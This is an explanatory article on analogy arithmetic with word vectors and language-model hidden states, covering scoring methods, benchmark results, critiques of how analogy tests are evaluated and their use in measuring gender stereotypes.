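The four points form a parallelogram. There is rarely an animal exactly at I, so the theory predicts that people will usually choose the option nearest to it and choose more distant options less often.

Thirty-five psychology students answered 30 questions, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ...", with chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep as the options. In every question, one option was within 0.5 units of the ideal point, about half the distance between deer and elephant on the map, and the other three were progressively farther away. The nearest option got 70.9% of the first choices and the farthest got less than 5%, compared with 25% each by chance.

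Rumelhart and Abrahamson also proposed a formula for these percentages:

P(option i) = e^(−αdᵢ) / (e^(−αd₁) + e^(−αd₂) + e^(−αd₃) + e^(−αd₄))

Here dᵢ is the distance of option i from the ideal point, and α determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. The formula is softmax with −αdᵢ as the score. The best value of α for the first experiment was 2.9, which gives probabilities of 77%, 18%, 4% and 1% for options at distances of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75.

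The theory also implies that people's answers depend only on the ideal point and the options. "Gorilla is to deer as bear is to what?" and "beaver is to sheep as dog is to what?" lead to almost the same point, so people should answer them the same way when given the same options. In a second experiment with 12 such pairs of questions, the answers were mostly similar but differed by more than chance would explain, even without the two largest discrepancies. Rumelhart and Abrahamson considered the theory correct to a first approximation.

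A third experiment used analogies to teach 25 people about three invented animals. One of them, the bof, lay between elephant and camel on the map. After the training, people rated how different a bof was from each of the 30 real mammals, and their average ratings correlated at 0.95 with the distances on the map. Several people described the bof as camel-sized.

Making such a map takes many human judgments. Thirty animals form 435 pairs, and a vocabulary of 82,000 words forms about 3.4 billion. Learning vectors from text avoids this work.

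### King − man + woman

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found in 2013 that the same arithmetic works on vectors from a recurrent language model. They had trained the model only to predict words, not to solve analogies, using 320 million words of broadcast news and a vocabulary of 82,000 words.

The general form of a question is a : a* :: b : ?, as in *man : woman :: king : ?*. The word b, here *king*, is the start word. The standard method, which later researchers named 3CosAdd, has four steps:

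1. Subtract the vector for a from the vector for a* to get the offset.
2. Add the offset to the vector for the start word.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the result and every word in the vocabulary except the three question words.
4. Choose the word with the highest cosine.

In a three-dimensional example, *man* is (2, 0.5, 0) and *woman* is (2, −0.5, 0.1), so the offset is (0, −1, 0.1). Adding it to *king*, at (1, 0.6, 2), gives (1, −0.4, 2.1).

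| Word | Vector | Cosine with (1, −0.4, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| *queen* | (0.8, −0.8, 2.1) | 0.98 |
| *king* | (1, 0.6, 2) | 0.91 |
| *woman* | (2, −0.5, 0.1) | 0.49 |
| *man* | (2, 0.5, 0) | 0.37 |

The answer is *queen*, even though the offset from *king* to *queen*, (−0.2, −1.4, 0.1), is about 40% longer than the one from *man* to *woman* and points in a slightly different direction. The answer is correct as long as no other permitted word is closer to the result. *King* itself is almost as close as *queen* here, and with real vectors it would often be closer if the method did not exclude it.

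Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested the method on 8,000 grammatical questions such as *work : worked :: accept : ?*. Their best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each and combined several models, answered 39.6% correctly. Guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that compresses a table of word counts, got between 11% and 17% right after training on the same text. Even when both used 640 numbers per word, the recurrent model's vectors scored 34.7% and LSA's 11.3%. The 1,600-number vectors did much better on verbs (62.2%) than on nouns (29.2%) or adjectives (23.9%).

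### The Google and BATS test sets

Most later results come from two larger collections of questions. The Google test set, which came with the word2vec program, has 19,544 questions on 14 relations. Five of the relations are about meaning or facts, such as currencies and family members, and nine are about grammar. Each relation has between 20 and 70 word pairs, and the questions combine every pair with every other pair in that relation.

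Two of the five relations about meaning link capitals to countries, and these two supply 56.7% of the questions on meaning (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016, *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*). A good score on capitals therefore raises the total considerably. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), GloVe vectors answer 79.6% of all Google questions correctly, but their average over the 14 relations is only 67.8%.

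Gladkova and colleagues built the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) to cover more kinds of relation equally. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Combining each pair with the 49 others gives 2,450 questions per relation and 98,000 in total. The relations form four groups of ten:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inflection (forms of one word) | *student : students*, *strong : stronger*, *follow : followed* |
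| Derivation (new words formed with prefixes or suffixes) | *able : unable*, *bake : baker*, *life : lifeless* |
| Dictionary relations | *sofa : couch*, *up : down*, *car : engine* |
| Facts about the world | *Athens : Greece*, *cat : kitten*, *blood : red* |

The grammatical questions in BATS leave out many ambiguous words. The Google set includes some, such as *walk : walks*, where both words can be nouns or verbs. BATS also accepts more than one answer when several are correct. For example, a dog is both a canine and a mammal.

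The same GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS, where most of the added relations were much harder than capitals and plurals. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that static vectors of the time scored roughly 40% to 75% on the Google set, and that even the best GloVe model stayed under 30% on BATS.

Neither collection closely resembles the analogies that interest psychologists. Half of the relations in BATS and nine of the 14 in the Google set are changes in word form. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) argues that these are trivially easy for people. Anyone given *try : trying* can continue the made-up verb *zoop* with *zooping*, without knowing what it means. Word2vec and GloVe can't do this because they ignore spelling and have no vector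 for *zoop*. They learn their vectors from which words appear near each other, so the grammatical questions are harder for them than they look.

Questions about meaning can have several reasonable answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to ...", which could be completed with *den*, *savanna* or *zoo*. Rumelhart and Abrahamson avoided this problem by asking people to rank four options, whereas the Google set and BATS require a word from the whole vocabulary.

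### Changing the scoring rule

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote 3CosAdd as a sum of ordinary word similarities. Let x be a candidate answer, and scale all word vectors to length 1. The dot product of x with b − a + a* is then

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

The cosine that 3CosAdd uses is this sum divided by the length of b − a + a*, which is the same for every candidate and so does not affect their order. The method therefore looks for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* but not to *man*. In the three-dimensional example, the sum is 1.02 for *queen* and 0.92 for *king*.

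One large term can dominate such a sum. For *London : England :: Baghdad : ?*, 3CosAdd chose the Iraqi city of Mosul over *Iraq*. These are the similarities in one of the two sets of vectors that Levy and Goldberg tested:

| Candidate | Cosine with *England* | Cosine with *London* | Cosine with *Baghdad* | 3CosAdd | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
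| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is 58% more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, because both are countries. But in absolute terms the advantage is only 0.018, which is less than *Mosul*'s advantage of 0.038 in similarity to *Baghdad*. Levy and Goldberg's alternative, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides instead:

score = cos(x, b) × cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

With multiplication, the ratio between two similarities matters, so a difference that is small in absolute terms but proportionally large can decide the answer. The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The formula needs similarities that are not negative, but cosines can be negative, so for word2vec vectors the researchers first replaced each cosine c with (c + 1)/2.

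Another rule compares only the direction of the offsets. It chooses the word with the highest value of

cos(x − b, a* − a)

This closely fits the idea of a shared offset, but it ignores how far x is from the start word. In the three-dimensional example, *queen* scores 0.990. A word at (1, −9.4, 2) would score 0.995, although it is ten units away from *king* and its cosine with the 3CosAdd result is only 0.39. When searching a whole vocabulary, the rule tends to find feminine words unrelated to royalty.

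Levy and Goldberg tested the three rules on word2vec vectors and on much longer vectors made directly from co-occurrence statistics, using 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia for both. The grammatical questions are those from the 2013 experiment:

| Vectors and rule | Grammatical questions | Google set |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, 3CosAdd | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Word2vec, 3CosMul | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| Word2vec, direction only | 9.3% | 14.5% |
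| Count vectors, 3CosAdd | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Count vectors, 3CosMul | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| Count vectors, direction only | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Direction alone did better on a different kind of test, in which a program ranks given word pairs by how well they fit a relation. In one example, the program judges how well *wife : ring* matches *king : crown* and *police : badge*. With word2vec vectors, the direction rule scored 44.8% and 3CosAdd scored 38.5%. The words in the given pairs are already related, so distance matters less and the direction of the offset is more informative.

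### Learning a relation from several pairs

A single example pair can be misleading. *Queen* is also the name of a band, so its vector reflects music as well as royalty, and the offset from *king* to *queen* includes some of that difference. Rogers and colleagues looked for the word that relates to *marry* as *reacquire* relates to *acquire*, then tried nine other verb pairs in place of *acquire : reacquire*. *Acquire : reacquire* led to *fiancée*, *tell : retell* to *betrothed* and *appear : reappear* to *marries*. Of the ten pairs, only *apply : reapply* led to *remarry*.

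Drozd and colleagues averaged the offsets of many word pairs and added the average to the start word's vector, a method they call 3CosAvg. If each offset is a shared part plus a deviation, and the deviations are unrelated to each other but similar in size, averaging 48 offsets leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the deviation to about a seventh of its usual size (the square root of 48 is 6.9).

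Their other method, LRCos, does not use an offset at all. To find the capital of France, it looks for a word that belongs to the class of capitals and is similar to *France*. A logistic regression classifier, which applies the function σ to a weighted sum of a word's numbers, learns the class from examples. *Tokyo*, *Beijing* and other capitals serve as positive examples, and the countries and some random words serve as negative ones. The score is

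score = P(x belongs to the class) × cos(x, b)

Suppose the classifier gives *Paris* and *Berlin* a probability of 0.9 each and *French* 0.05, and their cosines with *France* are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying each probability by its cosine gives scores of 0.63, 0.36 and 0.04, so *Paris* scores highest, even though *French* is more similar to *France*.

Drozd and colleagues tested all these methods on BATS. With skip-gram vectors, the accuracies were:

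| Method | Facts | Dictionary relations | Inflection | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 12.4% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 0.8% |
| 3CosAdd | 26.5% | 9.1% | 61.0% | 11.2% |
| 3CosAvg | 34.6% | 9.6% | 69.8% | 15.2% |
| LRCos | 43.6% | 15.4% | 87.2% | 45.6% |

LRCos helped most with derivation, probably because words with the same ending form a clear class. Words ending in *-ness*, for example, are all nouns for qualities. Synonyms have no such class, since the second word in a pair can be a noun, a verb or an adjective. LRCos still got about 85% of the dictionary questions wrong. In a small test of Russian noun endings with compressed count vectors, 3CosAdd scored 18.0%, 3CosAvg 19.2% and LRCos 43.1%.

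The comparison is unequal because 3CosAdd uses one example pair per question and the other two methods use 48. Still, it shows that the vectors contain information about many relations that 3CosAdd fails to find, so a low 3CosAdd score does not prove that the information is missing.

The gains also depend on the vectors. On the Google set, switching from 3CosAdd to LRCos raised the score of compressed count vectors from 58.1% to 74.6% but lowered GloVe's from 79.6% to 73.7%. GloVe therefore scored much higher than the count vectors under 3CosAdd but slightly lower under LRCos.

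The better results for 3CosAvg fit the idea that word pairs share an approximate offset. Those for LRCos are much weaker evidence for this, because a classifier can separate capitals from other words even if each country–capital pair has a different offset, as long as the capitals lie in one region.

### Which relations work

Gladkova and colleagues published separate results for all 40 BATS relations. These are some of the scores for compressed count vectors with a window of three words, using 3CosAdd:

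| Relation | Correct |
|---|---|
| *Athens : Greece* | 77% |
| *student : students* | 71% |
| *strong : stronger* | 61% |
| *up : down* | 33% |
| *follow : followed* | 32% |
| *Bolivia : Spanish* | 28% |
| *actor : actress* | 25% |
| *blood : red* | 18% |
| *sofa : couch* | 16% |
| *allow : allowable* | 4% |
| *life : lifeless* | 0% |
| *fox : den* | 0% |

GloVe did better than the count vectors on most relations, but largely the same relations were easy or hard for both. Even the relation between male and female words, which the famous example uses, worked only a quarter of the time with the count vectors.

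Some relations cannot have one exact offset. Spanish is a language of both Bolivia and Peru. If the same offset v led from both countries to *Spanish*, then Bolivia + v would equal Peru + v, and the two countries would have identical vectors. An approximate offset can still work when such words have similar vectors. Shared answers do not explain the failure on *life : lifeless*, where each word has one partner. Gladkova and colleagues expected inflection to be easier than meaning, but were surprised that derivation was so much harder than inflection.

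Changing the vectors helps some relations more than others. When Gladkova and colleagues increased the number of dimensions from 100 to 1,200, 19 relations scored best at the largest size or had not begun to decline by then. Another 14 peaked at a smaller size and then got worse. Once the vectors contain the information needed for a relation, extra dimensions may mostly add noise. Most relations, including many based on meaning, did best with context windows of two to four words. The best window sizes for grammar and meaning therefore differed less than other researchers had found.

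The wrong answers are often related to the question. For *cherry : red :: potato : ?*, the count vectors gave *potatoes* instead of *brown*. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, word2vec vectors wrongly gave *Fresno* for 82 questions about which state a city is in. Wrong answers that occurred at least ten times for the same relation, which Levy and Goldberg call defaults, made up 39% of word2vec's errors and 49% of the count vectors' errors. With verbs, a common error was the right verb in the wrong form, which occurred more than ten times as often as the wrong verb in the right form.

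### Analogies from word counts

Levy and Goldberg's count vectors are built without a neural network or compression, although the 2013 comparison with LSA had seemed to favour neural networks. Each number in a vector is the positive PMI of the word with one context, which is a particular context word in a particular position, such as *majesty* immediately before the word. With four positions and a vocabulary of 189,533, each vector has about 758,000 numbers, of which an average of 1,595 are nonzero.

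With 3CosMul, these vectors did slightly better than word2vec on the Google set and slightly worse on the grammatical questions. With 3CosAdd, they did much worse than word2vec on both. A researcher using only 3CosAdd could wrongly conclude that word2vec had learned relations that were absent from the counts. The longer vectors did contain those relations, but 3CosAdd failed to recover them. LSA's poor result may similarly be due to the kind of counts it used, its compression or the scoring rule.

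The two kinds of vectors have different strengths. These are some of the results for individual relations with 3CosMul:

| Relation in the Google set | Word2vec | Count vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Capitals of countries worldwide | 77.6% | 92.7% |
| Plural nouns | 72.2% | 76.1% |
| Male and female family members | 76.5% | 60.1% |
| Past tense | 65.8% | 48.9% |
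| Adjective to adverb | 24.3% | 14.0% |
| Currencies | 14.6% | 10.5% |

Word2vec and the count vectors were both right on the same 57.1% of the Google questions, and at least one was right on 77.8%. Very common words cause some of the count vectors' trouble with verbs. The count vectors answered *who* to 138 past-tense questions, a mistake word2vec never made.

Researchers can also inspect count vectors to see what a relation consists of. The vector for *king* has 51,409 non-zero numbers, and the three largest correspond to names of monarchs, such as *Tut* immediately after *king*. Levy and Goldberg multiplied the vectors for *woman* and *queen* number by number to find what the two words have in common. The largest products mostly corresponded to names of queens, and the most frequent shared contexts were *she*, *her* and common women's names. The gender relation therefore corresponds to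 identifiable differences in how often words occur near each other.

These results suggest that word2vec preserves relations already present in the co-occurrence statistics, which agrees with Levy and Goldberg's other finding that skip-gram's dot products approximate PMI. Vector arithmetic can solve analogies without neural training, although training produces vectors with far fewer dimensions and makes 3CosAdd work better.

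### Arithmetic inside a large language model

A large language model has a different hidden state for each occurrence of a word, so researchers must choose which vectors to add and subtract. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the language model Llama-2-7b. They put the same short phrase before every word in a task, such as "She travelled to" before place names, and took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer. Then they computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest vector belonged to *Beijing*.

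With these raw hidden states, the reported accuracy was 47%. A hidden state contains much more than a word's meaning, including its spelling and whether it begins with a capital letter. Feucht and colleagues suspected that this other information interfered with the arithmetic.

To reduce the interference, they used the model's own attention heads. An attention head is the part of a transformer that copies information from one position in the text to another. It first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix V, which compresses its 4,096 numbers to 128, and then by a matrix O, which expands them to 4,096 again. The product OV therefore determines what kind of information the head can copy. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning, called concept induction heads, and others that copy the exact token. Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying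 heads to get a single matrix L:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + ... + O₈₀V₈₀

They multiplied every hidden state by L before looking for the nearest vector, and accuracy rose to 80%. Multiplying by L changes which differences between vectors matter in this search. It does not affect the addition and subtraction, since L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) equals L(Athens − Greece + China).

Suppose the first two numbers in a hidden state represent meaning and the third represents spelling. *Athens* is (1, 1, 4), *Greece* is (1, 0, −2), *China* is (3, 0, 3) and *Beijing* is (3, 1, −1). Then *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* is (3, 1, 9), which is 10 units from *Beijing* but only 5.4 from *Athens*. If L keeps the first two numbers and removes the third, both this result and *Beijing* become (3, 1). The real L does not remove any direction completely, but accuracy did not fall when Feucht and colleagues reduced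 it to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096.

A matrix built from meaning-copying heads worked best for capitals and family members. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as asking the model directly after showing it five examples. A matrix built from token-copying heads did better on many changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verb forms such as *searches* worked only with the token-copying one. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix beat one built from all the attention heads.

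The 80% is not comparable with the scores of word2vec or GloVe, because Feucht and colleagues searched only the words in each task. The currency task has 30 pairs, so it has at most 60 possible answers, whereas Levy and Goldberg's methods chose from 189,533 words. But Feucht and colleagues allowed the question words as answers, and some of the wrong answers were question words. The improvement from 47% to 80% is more informative than either figure alone, because it shows how much the result depends on which part of the hidden state a researcher examines.

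The arithmetic cannot represent "opposite" as a single offset. If adding v to *possible* gives *impossible*, adding v to *impossible* should give *possible*, because each is the opposite of the other. Adding v twice would then lead back to the starting point, so v would have to be zero and the two words would have the same vector. A narrower relation, such as adding a negative prefix, can have an offset because it goes in only one direction. That may be why word2vec got 37% of the opposites right in the Google set, where the pairs are of the type *likely : unlikely*. The 33% for *up : down* in BATS probably comes more from opposites being close neighbours than from a shared offset.

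In these experiments, the researchers added and subtracted the vectors themselves. A high score shows that the hidden states are arranged in a way that suits this arithmetic, but the model might not use that arrangement when it predicts words. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for evidence that models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters do use it. They put examples of a relation in the prompt and studied how the models completed a new case, as in *Poland : Warsaw :: China : Beijing*.

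For several tasks involving capital cities, capital letters and the past tense, a key step was a simple addition to the hidden state. The feedforward layers, which process each position separately after attention has brought in information from other positions, usually made this addition. This is the closest counterpart to adding an offset to a start word, because the model does it while predicting. Merullo and colleagues found that models sometimes solve relational tasks this way, so a correct completion does not by itself show that a model used vector addition.

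## Checking what an analogy score measures

A correct answer to an analogy question does not prove that the two offsets are parallel. 3CosAdd chooses the permitted word nearest to the result of the arithmetic, and the right word may be nearest only because it was already close to the start word. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) illustrates the problem with the question *debug : debugging :: scream : ?*.

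Suppose *debug* is (0, 1, −0.3), *debugging* is (0, 1, 0.3), *scream* is (1, 0, 0) and *screaming* is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The offset from *debug* to *debugging* is (0, 0, 0.6), and the offset from *scream* to *screaming* is (−0.2, 0.6, 0). The two offsets are at a right angle, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the first offset to *scream* gives (1, 0, 0.6).

| Word | Cosine with (1, 0, 0.6) |
|---|---|
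| *scream* | 0.86 |
| *screaming* | 0.69 |
| *whisper*, at (0.5, −0.9, 0) | 0.42 |
| *debugging* | 0.15 |

*Scream* is the nearest word, but 3CosAdd excludes it because it is in the question. It therefore returns *screaming*, which is correct even though the offset did not help find it.

### Allowing the question words as answers

Linzen ran 3CosAdd on the Google set with skip-gram vectors and allowed every word as an answer. The nearest word was the start word in 93% of cases and a* in 5%, so at most 2% of the answers were right. With the usual exclusions, the same method got about 60% right.

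The drop is smaller with some other vectors. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, found that letting the method return question words cut GloVe's score on the Google set from 71.9% to 19.4%. When the method wrongly returned a question word, it was the start word 99% of the time. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested the word2vec vectors that Google trained on news. Allowing question words as answers cut the score from 74% to 21% with 3CosAdd and from 75% to 47% with 3CosMul.

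Excluding the words in the question makes sense for someone who wants good answers, and Linzen notes that people would rule them out too. But it is a problem when researchers treat the resulting score as evidence of how the vectors are arranged, because the exclusion accounts for much of the score.

The exclusion can also rule out correct answers. Rogers and colleagues give the example *snow : white :: sugar : ?*, where the answer is *white* again. BATS contains several relations of this kind, including colours and national languages. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020), word2vec's BATS score for inflection fell from 68.6% to 9.9% when the question words were allowed as answers. Its score for facts about the world rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.3%, probably because some correct answers repeat a question word.

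### Baselines that ignore the offset

Linzen proposed comparing 3CosAdd with simpler methods that cannot benefit from parallel offsets. One returns the start word's nearest neighbour and ignores the other two words. This method got 70% of plural nouns right, and Rogers and colleagues note that 3CosAdd added only about 10 points. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it got 45% right. The score for plurals therefore mostly shows that words like *banana* and *bananas* are close together.

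Another baseline adds a* to the start word without subtracting a, so it looks for a word similar to both. These are the overall scores for three sets of vectors that differ in their context windows:

| Window on each side | 3CosAdd | a* + start word | Start word's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The vectors with the two-word window have the lowest 3CosAdd score but the largest gain over both baselines, so they provide the best evidence of consistent offsets. The baselines do not fully explain the 3CosAdd scores, because 3CosAdd beat them in every relation, though by widely varying margins.

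Linzen also reversed the questions, so that *debug : debugging :: scream : ?* became *debugging : debug :: screaming : ?*. Reversal only changes the sign of the offsets, so it should not affect a score that measures how parallel they are. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For capitals of well-known countries it fell from 90% to 53%, and for US cities and their states from 69% to 17%. The cities are partly a special case, because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct. Across relations, the change in 3CosAdd's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset.

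Using GloVe and BATS, Rogers and colleagues sorted questions by the cosine similarity between the start word and the answer, and found that accuracy fell as the two got farther apart. In nearly 40% of the questions that 3CosAdd answered correctly, the start word and the answer were within ten neighbours of each other. Overall accuracy was 59% for inflection, 26% for facts and 8% for derivation. (The paper prints these as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but they are fractions.) Derivation may be hard because a word like *happiness* is a different part of speech from *happy* and so appears in different contexts.

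3CosMul and LRCos also did worse on distant answers. But LRCos, which learns the class of the answer from examples, scored just as well when the question words were allowed as answers, presumably because the start word rarely belongs to that class.

A link between accuracy and closeness can be reasonable. If being a capital is the main difference between *Paris* and *France*, their vectors should otherwise be similar. But a word can take part in hundreds of relations and, as Rogers and colleagues point out, its vector cannot be close to those of all the words it is related to. A test that rewards closeness therefore favours relations between words whose vectors happen to be close.

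### When the answer beats the start word

The decomposition in Fournier and colleagues' paper leads to a simple condition for when 3CosAdd prefers the correct answer to the start word. Let b* be the correct answer, p the offset a* − a from the example pair, and q the offset b* − b that would lead exactly to the answer. Scale all word vectors to length 1. The result of the arithmetic is b + p, and the answer has a higher cosine with it than the start word does if

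(b + p) · b* > (b + p) · b

Subtracting the right side from the left, and using b* − b = q, gives

b · q + p · q > 0

The value of b · q follows from the lengths. Since b* = b + q, and both b and b* have length 1,

1 = 1 + 2(b · q) + |q|²

so b · q = −|q|²/2. The condition becomes p · q > |q|²/2. Dividing by the lengths of p and q turns it into a condition on the cosine of the angle between them:

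cos(p, q) > |q| / (2|p|)

If the offsets are equally long, their cosine must be above 1/2, which means an angle of less than 60 degrees.

For vectors of length 1, the word with the higher cosine is also the closer one. Adding p to the start word must therefore move the result more than halfway along q, the offset from the start word to the answer. Otherwise, the start word remains closer. If p and q are equally long and their cosine is 0.3, the result moves only 30% of the way towards the answer, and the rest of the movement is sideways.

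When p and q are equally long, the required cosine is 1/2 however similar the start word and the answer are. A more similar pair has a shorter q, but p is then shorter too. This bears on a disagreement about why the result is usually closest to the start word. Rogers and colleagues and Schluter suggest that the example offset is too short to move the result away from the start word. Fournier and colleagues reply that the offsets of different pairs are about equally long, so if the offset from b to b* is long enough, one from another pair should be too. In the word2vec vectors, the offsets were about as long as the word vectors themselves, so the main problem is their direction.

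The average cosines between offsets for the same relation are well below 1/2. With word2vec vectors and BATS, Fournier and colleagues found 0.295 for inflection, 0.198 for facts, 0.156 for derivation and 0.031 for dictionary relations such as synonyms. On average, an offset from another pair covers about 30% of the distance to the answer for inflection and 3% for dictionary relations. Some offsets pass the halfway point, which is why a minority of answers are still right when the question words are allowed as answers.

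Averaging many offsets, as 3CosAvg does, cannot remove this difficulty. The dot product of q with the average offset is the average of its dot products with the separate offsets, so the average cosine must still exceed 1/2 for the answer to score higher than the start word. Averaging does reduce the sideways movement, which helps the answer score higher than other words.

Once 3CosAdd excludes the start word, the answer only has to beat those other words. Its dot product with the result is

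(b + p) · b* = b · b* + p · q + p · b

The term p · b is the same for every candidate. Fournier and colleagues found that b · b*, the similarity between the start word and the answer, was the largest term. The term p · q, which reflects how parallel the offsets are, was almost always smaller. An analogy can therefore score high even when its offsets are far from parallel, as in the *scream* example.

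### Measuring the offsets directly

The regularity may exist even if the test is flawed. Fournier and colleagues argue that critics of analogies often left it unclear whether they were rejecting the test or the claim that relations have consistent directions. An average cosine of 0.295 is too low for 3CosAdd to work without exclusions, but it may still be much higher than the average for unrelated offsets. When Fournier and colleagues paired random words, the average cosine between the offsets was 0.

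Their first measure, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine between all the offsets in a relation:

OCS = average of cos(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all pairs of different offsets oᵢ and oⱼ

A high OCS can still be misleading, because it can result from countries and capitals forming two separate clusters. Suppose *France* is at (0, 1), *China* at (0, −1), *Paris* at (10, −1) and *Beijing* at (10, 1). The offset from *France* to *Paris* is (10, −2) and the one from *China* to *Beijing* is (10, 2), and their cosine is 0.92 because both lead from the countries to the capitals. The cosine is even higher for the wrong pairs. It is 1, because the offsets from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris* are both (10, 0). These vectors distinguish capitals from countries but don't encode which capital belongs to which country.

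Schluter uses a similar argument to show that grouping similar words is not enough to produce parallel offsets. If nationalities such as *Dane* and *Frenchman* form one group of vectors and languages such as *Danish* and *French* form another, swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* leaves the average similarity within each group unchanged. But the arithmetic that led to *Dane* now leads to *Frenchman*. The argument doesn't show that training cannot produce parallel offsets. In real training text, *Dane* and *Danish* probably both occur near *Copenhagen*, so the original and swapped vectors would not fit the text equally well.

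Schluter's warning about pictures has the same basis. Papers often show analogies as parallel lines in two dimensions, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If the plotted words form two clusters, PCA tends to place one on each side of the picture, so the lines between them look roughly parallel however the words are paired.

Fournier and colleagues therefore compare true pairs with shuffled ones. They keep the start words of a relation and reassign the answers at random, avoiding true pairs, so that *France* might go with *Beijing*. Their pairing consistency score (PCS) is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than a randomly chosen cosine between two shuffled offsets, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

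| Relation type in BATS | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS, true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly has a consistent direction, and derivation has a weaker one. For facts, most of the concentration remains after shuffling, so it comes largely from clusters. Pairing the start words of one factual relation with the answers of another gave an even higher OCS, 0.260, although these pairs share no relation. The scores for facts and dictionary relations are only slightly above chance, but each is an average over ten relations, and some may score higher.

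These figures support a limited version of the claim about equal relations. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than chance. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the differences for ten gender pairs, including *she : he* and *daughter : son*, were also not parallel, partly because words such as *man* have several uses. A single direction still accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

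Measuring the offsets directly can change which vectors look best. These are Fournier and colleagues' results for inflection:

| Vectors | 3CosAdd, question words excluded | 3CosAdd, question words allowed | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.851 |
| GloVe | 64.5% | 22.4% | 0.860 |
| BERT, static token vectors | 56.8% | 1.8% | 0.821 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0% | 22.6% | 0.924 |
| GPT-2, static token vectors | 11.9% | 1.9% | 0.651 |

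Numberbatch, which combines text with a hand-built network of word relations, does poorly on the standard test but has the most consistent offsets. Word2vec's 3CosAdd score is lower for derivation (15.8%) than for facts (19.8%), but its PCS is much higher for derivation.

### Gender stereotypes in analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the Google News vectors to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." and got *homemaker*. The same vectors produced "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse". Such analogies became standard examples of how word vectors absorb stereotypes from text.

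Nissim and colleagues object that the software could not have answered *computer programmer* or *doctor*, because both were question words. They repeated some well-known questions with 3CosAdd and allowed every word:

| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man : doctor :: woman : ?* | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he : doctor :: she : ?* | *nurse* | *doctor* |
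| *man : computer programmer :: woman : ?* | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The answers in the last column are not evidence that the vectors are neutral, though, so neither version of the question measures bias well. 3CosAdd usually returns the start word unless the offsets are within about 60 degrees of each other, so it would often return *doctor* whether or not the vectors were biased. Nissim and colleagues give "man is to king as woman is to king" as an example of the same behaviour.

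It is also unclear which relation some of these questions test. The answer *gynecologist* may reflect the sex of the patients rather than that of the doctor. When the question words are allowed as answers, the same vectors complete "man is to doctor as dog is to ..." with *veterinarian*.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a second method that does not require anyone to choose an occupation. It takes only *she* and *he* and searches for pairs of words x and y with the highest value of

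cos(she − he, x − y)

as long as x and y are no more than a distance of 1 apart (with all vectors scaled to length 1). Ten people judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as *queen : king*, and at least half considered 29 stereotyped, such as *nurse : surgeon*.

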